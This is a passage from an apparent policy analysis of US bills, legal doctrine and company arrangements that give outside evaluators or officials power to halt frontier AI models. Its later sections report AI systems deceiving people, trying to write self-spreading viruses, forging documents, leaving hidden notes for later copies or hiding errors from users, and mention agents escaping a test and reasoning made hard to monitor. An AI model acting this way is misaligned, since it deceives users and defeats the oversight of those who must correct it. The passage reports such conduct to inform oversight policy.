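- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes its operators' control.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. If a red team catches a model hiding its abilities in a test, the department has no ground for an order until the model does the same thing in ordinary use.

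The exclusion might cover the breach that supporters cite as the reason for the bill. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode arose from a structured test. Officials could reply that the test ended when OpenAI's agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, has a similar gap. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the law's definition covers only death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

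A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request fails if the department doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order stays in force while the department reconsiders, and the bill sets neither an expiry date nor conditions for restarting the system.

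The department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. Companies might challenge the fine because the department would impose it itself, after a hearing. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud in its own tribunal, because the defendant was entitled to a jury. The same argument may fail here, since a claim that a company disobeyed a shutdown order seems less like a traditional lawsuit than a fraud claim does.

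Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, points out in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that under the bill the government, rather than a private party, decides when and how to use the switch. She expects some opposition because the shutdown functions are costly to build.

### A licensed verifier that must raise the alarm

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, gives outside evaluators a larger role. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. This requirement applies once a developer and its affiliates have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

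The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the text first. If the verifier recommended a correction, the company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. A company that refused access or failed to reply would face fines of up to $1 million a day, but the verification rules contain no separate fine for declining to follow a recommendation.

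The verifier's strongest power is a compulsory referral to the Secretary of Commerce, which it must make within 72 hours of deciding that a model's safeguards are inadequate and that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in a specified way, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. Nobody has to have been hurt already, so a red-team result could support an order under this bill, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act excludes what happens in a test.

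The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power would apply to every developer above the computing threshold, including those too small to need a verifier. The government would have to learn of danger from these smaller developers' models through incident reports or its own work.

However, the Secretary does not have to act on a referral, answer it by a deadline or explain a refusal. The twice-yearly report to Congress would list the orders issued, but it would not have to list the referrals that led to no action. Courts would probably not force the Secretary to act, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review an agency's decision to leave a law unenforced. State attorneys general could sign up to receive referrals, so a refusal might not stay secret, but they could not order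 the halt themselves. Requiring the Secretary to reply in writing within a few days would make the verifier's warning much harder to ignore, without giving a private body any public power.

The two bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. If Congress passed both as written, a company could argue that a Homeland Security shutdown order was unenforceable.

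Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, three from each party, and shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, published a summary of a revised version. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unreleased. Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends in early January lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. It describes voters as having given lawmakers a mandate on AI but says it is unclear what form the effort will take.

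### An evaluator that cannot block

OpenAI published its own plan for federal law on 2 June 2026. Before public release, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, for instance because it was short-staffed, the developer could release the model without penalty.

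In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause. She concludes that an evaluator without the power to withhold permission is not a gate, and compares the arrangement to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A developer that disagreed with CAISI would have to publish the findings and its response, and might be liable later if people were hurt. Khan thinks this is workable for most harms but not for a catastrophe, which a later lawsuit cannot undo.

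The deadline makes the problem worse, because the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan would replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension, or give CAISI enough money to keep up. She notes that an early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation implied funding of about $100 million a year, and she expects salaries for scarce experts to constrain CAISI more than computing power. She also credits the blueprint with avoiding a single government censor between a company and its customers. She considers that aim legitimate but sees a real downside for safety.

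Writing in May about an executive order then under discussion, Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without any consequence is not meaningful oversight, and that a review the companies help design is not independent. The order that followed in early June relied, by Khan's account, on voluntary review before release, so it left developers free to proceed.

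### State laws and the White House accord

State laws have so far concentrated on disclosure and auditing. OpenAI based its list of proposed federal duties on Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The list includes tests for severe risks, published safety plans, an annual outside audit, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, but it does not give any outside body the power to halt an AI system. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), published in July, names the same three state laws as ones the FRONTIER Act was meant to displace.

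Two other California measures deal with the evaluators themselves, but their original versions would not have let a private evaluator order a halt. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits, but they could have released models without it. AB 1405, as first introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and avoid conflicts of interest.

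Federal law could prevent a state from giving an outside evaluator the power to block a release. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside verification of catastrophic risk, expressly including any requirement for certification or approval before release. The November revision would reverse this by preserving state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

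The industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, argued at a debate on 1 December that differing state rules burden small companies most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but opposed a three-year freeze on state law because three years is "a lifetime in AI".

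The White House accord of September 2026 has less legal force than any of these laws. It is voluntary, so a company that pledged to work with an outside auditor and then ignored it would not break any statute. The company might still get into legal trouble if it lied about the audit, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims.

| Instrument | Who evaluates | Who can halt a model | Trigger | Status |
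|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | The AI Office or independent experts it appoints | The European Commission | Breach of duties, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Law; fines possible from August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No outside evaluator | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident outside testing | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
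| FRONTIER Act | A licensed private verifier, for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees; sponsor announced a revision in November 2026 |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Only the developer | None | A company's proposal, June 2026 |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Only the developer | None | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

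### Why Congress cannot simply hand the order to a private body

A bill could try to let the licensed verifier issue the order without the Secretary, but it would face a doctrine that goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the producers of most of the country's coal agree with most miners on maximum working hours that were binding on every mine. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power over a business to private people who might be its competitors.

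Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a different arrangement, in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Private bodies could help the government as long as they remained under its authority. Courts have since disagreed about how much supervision is enough and when it has to happen.

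The closest parallel to a stop order is a recent dispute over expelling a brokerage firm. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices brokers under SEC supervision. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it by law, so expulsion usually ends their business. When FINRA started a fast-track case to expel Alpine Securities, the firm sued, objecting that it could be out of business before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

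In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to win on this point. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for seeking review had passed, but it allowed FINRA to hold its hearing. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. The ruling was preliminary and concerned one kind of penalty, but the reasoning would apply to an AI evaluator whose order did irreparable damage before any official had considered it.

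Courts disagreed more openly about horseracing. In 2020 Congress authorized a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. A federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled this unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC, which was supposed to supervise the authority, could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks.

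Appeals courts then disagreed about the revised law. One in Cincinnati upheld it in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2024. Also in 2024, the New Orleans court upheld the authority's rulemaking power but not its enforcement power, because the authority could investigate, search and punish people before the FTC became involved. A third court, in St. Louis, sided with the authority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the New Orleans and St. Louis rulings and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case it had just allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund, because the government agency still made the final decisions.

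A statute that lets a private red team test a model, recommend changes and alert an official therefore carries fairly little legal risk. If the red team is to halt the model itself, a government body needs real control over the order, and under the Alpine ruling it may need to exercise that control before the order causes serious harm. This could delay an emergency stop, which is useful only if it takes effect at once.

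As a compromise, an evaluator's report of imminent danger could trigger a pause of a few hours, which would lapse unless an official confirmed it. A brief interruption does much less damage than expelling a broker, so the company would have a weaker case than Alpine did. No court has ruled on such a pause for AI, and the New Orleans court's reasoning suggests that some judges would still object.

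A contract gives the evaluator more freedom. If a company voluntarily promises to obey an outside team, the team's power comes from the company, not Congress, so *Carter Coal* does not apply. That could change if the government refused to license any developer that would not sign, because the promise would no longer be truly voluntary.

### What a fair order would contain

A company is normally entitled to a hearing before the government takes something valuable from it, but courts make exceptions for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut a mine without a prior hearing if it posed an immediate danger. Mine operators could ask for temporary relief and get a decision within five days. Stopping an AI model before hearing from the company can therefore be lawful if the danger is urgent and the hearing follows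 quickly.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure of the bills. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The order must identify the model, the conduct that creates the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It can apply to one use or one group of users instead of the whole model, so a hospital that relies on the model for something harmless could keep using it.

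The first order is provisional and lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order, but also chooses the hearing officer. After that, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it repeatedly, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the stated conditions are met, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

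Until a final order followed, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order. A company could therefore lose 45 days of business before getting ordinary judicial review, whereas ARI would require officials to go to a judge within 72 hours. Investigators may well need more than three days to understand a new kind of failure, but a judge could extend an order for that purpose, so the difficulty of the investigation does not justify delaying ordinary review for six weeks.

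Someone also has to verify that an order is genuine. TJ Marlin, who runs the security company Guardrail Technologies, supports a shutdown law but told Computer Weekly that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract people who want to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. He adds that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves open what happens when a false alarm takes down something critical. A private red team would probably be easier to impersonate than a government department, so its orders would need strong authentication and a second person to confirm them.

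Liability for mistakes is the least settled part. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. But the protection covers losses that result when a catastrophic risk materialises, so it would not cover a company's losses if a verifier raised a false alarm and the Secretary halted a harmless model.

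As worded, the clause therefore protects a verifier that misses a danger more clearly than one that reports a danger that isn't there, which is the wrong way round if verifiers are to be encouraged to speak up. Congress could fix this by extending the protection to good-faith referrals. The company would then usually bear the loss, since US law makes it hard to recover money from the government for a mistaken exercise of judgment. A compensation fund for clearly unjustified orders could spread the cost, but officials who had to pay from their own budget might become too cautious.

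### When rivals agree to stop

Contracts avoid the delegation problem, but a pause that several companies agree on may violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under Alaga and Schuett's shared-auditor plan, companies agree in advance to hold back products when a rival's model fails a test, and cartels also restrict supply by agreement. Using an independent auditor doesn't necessarily help, because the restraint lies in the companies' agreement to obey the auditor.

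Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss fees with customers until a customer had chosen an engineer. They argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that argument to Congress. AI companies might argue that their case is different because the pause is short, responds to a specific test failure and involves no agreement on prices. They would still face a legal risk, and rivals or customers could sue for three times their losses.

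Poor procedure adds to the antitrust risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their direct telephone lines to two nonmember dealers in Texas, without giving the dealers reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had violated antitrust law, and the missing procedure was central to the decision. A private stop authority would therefore benefit from providing notice, reasons and an appeal even where the Constitution does not require them.

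Government approval helps only if officials actually supervise the private body. A North Carolina dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth and claimed the immunity that states have from antitrust law. In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because market participants controlled the board and the state did not actively supervise it. A state that let AI companies' representatives sit on a body with the power to halt AI systems would face the same problem.

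The safest arrangement is for each company to sign separately with its own evaluator and make no promise about what rivals will do, but this gives up the main advantage of a joint pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal, in which the stops on training and release begin only once enough laboratories have joined, depends on the kind of mutual commitment a court would look for. Companies could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object, although its answer would not bind private plaintiffs. A statutory exemption would be more secure, and Congress could limit it to pauses that follow a named test and end by a fixed date.

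### Unelected experts and a shared outlook

The public might not accept even a lawful stop order. One objection is that nobody elected the people who would issue it. OpenAI's blueprint makes part of this argument in calling for governments, rather than any one company or interest group, to decide the pace of AI. The usual answer is to separate facts from values. Legislators decide how much danger is acceptable, experts test whether a model exceeds that limit, and an official accountable to voters gives the order.

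The FRONTIER Act only partly follows that division. Its verifiers must judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which involves questions that tests can't settle, such as how many lives a faster cure for cancer is worth. Congress would be delegating a political judgment to private firms, although their findings lead to recommendations and referrals, and the Secretary's emergency order depends on the narrower question of whether catastrophe is imminent.

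A related worry is that the experts will all think alike. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Khan thinks a revolving door between the laboratories and their evaluators is almost unavoidable, since few people learn to test frontier models anywhere else. Such evaluators may share the industry's assumptions about what counts as an acceptable risk. A company might complain of the opposite bias if its evaluators came from organisations founded on the belief that advanced AI could kill everyone.

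Khan recommends rules that make evaluators step aside from cases involving former employers, and waiting periods before they change jobs. She also questions whether an industry with about five frontier developers needs private evaluators at all. She argues that government staff could do the testing themselves, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest, though the tests would then be independent only of the companies and not of the government.

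Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order a second assessment to check a verifier's findings, and Congress's audit office would report each year on whether verifiers were independent. The second assessment would be more informative if people with a different background did it. If two teams that disagree about AI in general find the same fault, the finding is harder to dismiss as ideology.

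### Incumbents and governments with other motives

Large companies could turn the rules against smaller ones. Khan compares audits and compulsory evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. She also warns that whoever defines the measurements decides what counts as dangerous, even if the statute looks neutral. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers it tests. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but wants it to keep the final say, publish the methods and have outsiders validate them.

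Competitors have misused safety standards before. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people with ties to a competitor of Hydrolevel had used their positions in the society to produce a letter suggesting that Hydrolevel's boiler safety device broke the society's code. The competitor's sales staff showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An AI evaluator should not let staff on loan from one developer judge that developer's rivals, because a stop order could do more damage than the letter did.

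The FRONTIER Act sets very high thresholds for compulsory verification, which protects start-ups. The department may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so officials cannot gradually extend the rules to small firms. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law until Congress changes it. Some in the industry think the rules are too demanding even for the largest firms. An earlier draft from the same sponsors drew complaints about its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

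A government might also use a stop to punish a company it dislikes. Officials already have substantial power to act against AI companies, as Anthropic's case shows. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government ordered the shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. Fudan University's account describes a narrower order to suspend foreign users' access. Neither account establishes that the motive was political, but without published criteria and a quick appeal, outsiders can't easily tell a justified order from a vindictive one.

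The FRONTIER Act would bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure, and a company could sue if an official tried to bypass it. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary could not keep replacing an expired provisional order with a new one unless the facts had materially changed.

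A president might still avoid the restriction by citing export controls or espionage, because it applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the ground for the action. A court would then have to work out the real motive. The president can also dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at will. Provisional orders need not be published, and 45 days would be long enough to ruin a product launch or help a favoured competitor catch up.

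Requiring an outside evaluator's finding before any order would make such abuse harder, because a president would need the evaluator's cooperation as well as the Secretary's. The FRONTIER Act does not require such a finding. The Secretary can act without a referral and can issue a provisional order before any technical assessment exists. However, if a finding were compulsory, a slow or captured evaluator could prevent the government from stopping a dangerous model. An exception for emergencies would let officials issue an order immediately, but it would lapse after a few days unless an independent team confirmed the danger.

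## What outside evaluators may do inside AI companies today

In 2025 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even among its own staff. Apollo gave this advice because the version it tested, saved before training had finished, deceived people so often when deception would help it reach a goal. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading viruses, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Many of the scenarios were extreme, and Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

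Anthropic itself published the advice in May 2025, in the system card (a report on a model's testing and safeguards) for the finished model, Claude Opus 4. It attributed much of the behaviour to the early snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions. It said later training had largely corrected this, and it released the model. Apollo's published assessment covered only the early snapshot, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own tests to judge whether the correction had worked.

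Apollo's warning came early enough for Anthropic to change the model before customers received it. But Anthropic alone decided when the model was ready. Under a release gate, someone outside the company would also have had to approve the finished version.

### Early copies and internal documents

Apollo's access was fairly typical of the time. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British governments' AI safety institutes.

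Some evaluators also saw how a company reasoned about risk. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it had access to internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. With this material, an evaluator can check the company's argument that a model is safe, as well as the model's behaviour.

In a later review in May 2026, METR (2026) publicly disagreed with Anthropic, finding that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size, its framing and the breadth of its questions.

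### Anthropic's pledge and its first evaluator

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and, in Amodei's words, the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same.

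Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture had bought, would lead the work, which includes red-teaming new models and testing their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist.

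Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. If Faculty found a fault serious enough to take Claude off the market, Accenture, its parent company, would have to explain the interruption to its own clients.

A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the signatories want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also want control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

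The objection is strong, although Accenture's size gives it some independence, since it could survive the loss of Anthropic's fees more easily than a small firm that depends on testing contracts. Faculty worked with AI laboratories before joining Accenture, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition*, so it has expertise that an evaluator with no ties to the industry might lack. But neither size nor expertise removes Accenture's interest in keeping Claude available.

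### METR's place at Anthropic

In October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. According to Reuters, Anthropic cannot veto the findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (a model's internal design) are off limits. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

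The exclusion of architecture could matter a great deal because evaluators often read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and some designs might make that reasoning harder to follow. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a design that improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. If Anthropic adopted a similar design, METR could report that its monitoring had become less effective but might be unable to tell the public why.

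Anthropic is creating three levels of terms for outside evaluators, and METR has the best. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators at the planned middle level would receive more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval, subject to redactions that they could publicly dispute.

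A company may expand an evaluator's role over time. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. Waiting lets the company learn whether a new partner can protect confidential information. But the evaluator knows during this trial period that Anthropic will decide whether to expand its role, which makes a harsh report riskier for the evaluator.

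Even METR had weaker rights shortly before. Its summary of a test of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, covered only whether the model could speed up AI research. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its powers, because bank examiners report to agencies that can order a bank to change its practices. METR reports to the public and to Anthropic, and neither has to act on its findings.

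### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI systems behave. Their assignments differ in scope and length. The agreements focus on models during training and internal use.

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will examine:

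- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had found its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving instructions during training for future versions to hide errors from users, which makes these claims worth testing. Apollo may examine relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

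METR will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful actions, which can also teach it to cheat. METR may sample versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks and the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. It will choose its own priorities within those limits. A second assessment would test the monitors, but METR and OpenAI had agreed on it only provisionally when OpenAI announced the work.

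Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaining a reward without doing the intended task). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refuses. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment but does not pay Transluce.

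Transluce plans a fuller assessment in 2027. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Transluce then intends to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Such a study would bear most directly on the power to halt a system, because even an excellent test doesn't protect anyone if managers ignore a failure.

Goodfire's role is the hardest to distinguish from ordinary technical help. Its researchers study the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor training, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and correct them. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but a team that helps fix a model is badly placed to judge it independently afterwards.

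### What an evaluator may repeat

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If an employee said that managers had ignored an alarm, for example, Apollo could look for the alarm in the monitoring records. If Apollo had no access to those records and OpenAI refused to confirm the story, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

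The rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, repeat rumours or reveal trade secrets, and a company should have a chance to correct errors. But the most useful witness may be someone who will speak only if managers do not find out. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews, which would help such a person much more than Apollo's procedure does.

Apollo and Transluce also face different limits on what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and any other non-public information, which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. Both evaluators can explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

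Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious danger in one, it would have to rely on people inside OpenAI to act. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

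This route to the committee probably comes closer to stop authority than anything else in the agreements. An evaluator can bring evidence to people who do not report to the chief executive and who can hold back a model. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and Transluce's published terms do not require the committee to respond or to explain publicly why it took no action.

| Evaluator | Access | Pay | Publication | Power to stop |
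|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Anthropic planned for nonprofits to use their own funds | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | None |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Promised to be close to an employee's; details unsettled in October | Anthropic pays directly | Unsettled in October | None known |
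| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | Unclear | Own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence | None known |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Unclear | Confidential information may be redacted | None known |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records for six weeks | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | Own report, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models | None, but it can appeal to a board committee |
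| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems used in training | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings made public | None known |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Several safety researchers said the November agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She also thought that only two of the four groups would be allowed to talk to staff. She argued that employees help evaluators notice what they have missed.

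Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI said that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

METR's assignment is also narrower than the one it proposed. In October, it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying a similar question. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be less extensive than METR's proposal. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which gives the magazine a reason to be critical, but the acknowledgement comes from OpenAI itself.

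Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners but concludes that it had not met Altman's commitment. OpenAI said the agreements supported its promises under the White House accord. The accord asked only for independent assessment and did not say how it should work, so it was easier to meet than a standard of employee-like access.

### The dispute over publication

In private, the companies sought some terms that did not match their public statements about editorial independence. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic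 announced the terms with METR.

Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

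The companies' fear of leaks is understandable, because an evaluator could unintentionally carry one company's training methods to a rival. People who spoke to Reuters said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Observers would make confidential interviews difficult. The ban would be easier to defend, but METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would need separate teams if it applied to individual evaluators.

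The hardest cases arise when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A training method, for example, might explain why a model learned to deceive people and also be valuable to a competitor. Anthropic's terms with METR let the evaluator dispute a redaction in public. Readers then know the two disagree but cannot judge who is right. A neutral person with access to the unredacted text could settle such disputes, but Anthropic's terms with METR and Transluce's with OpenAI do not provide for one outside the company.

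Companies may not need a veto to influence what an evaluator writes. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is one example.

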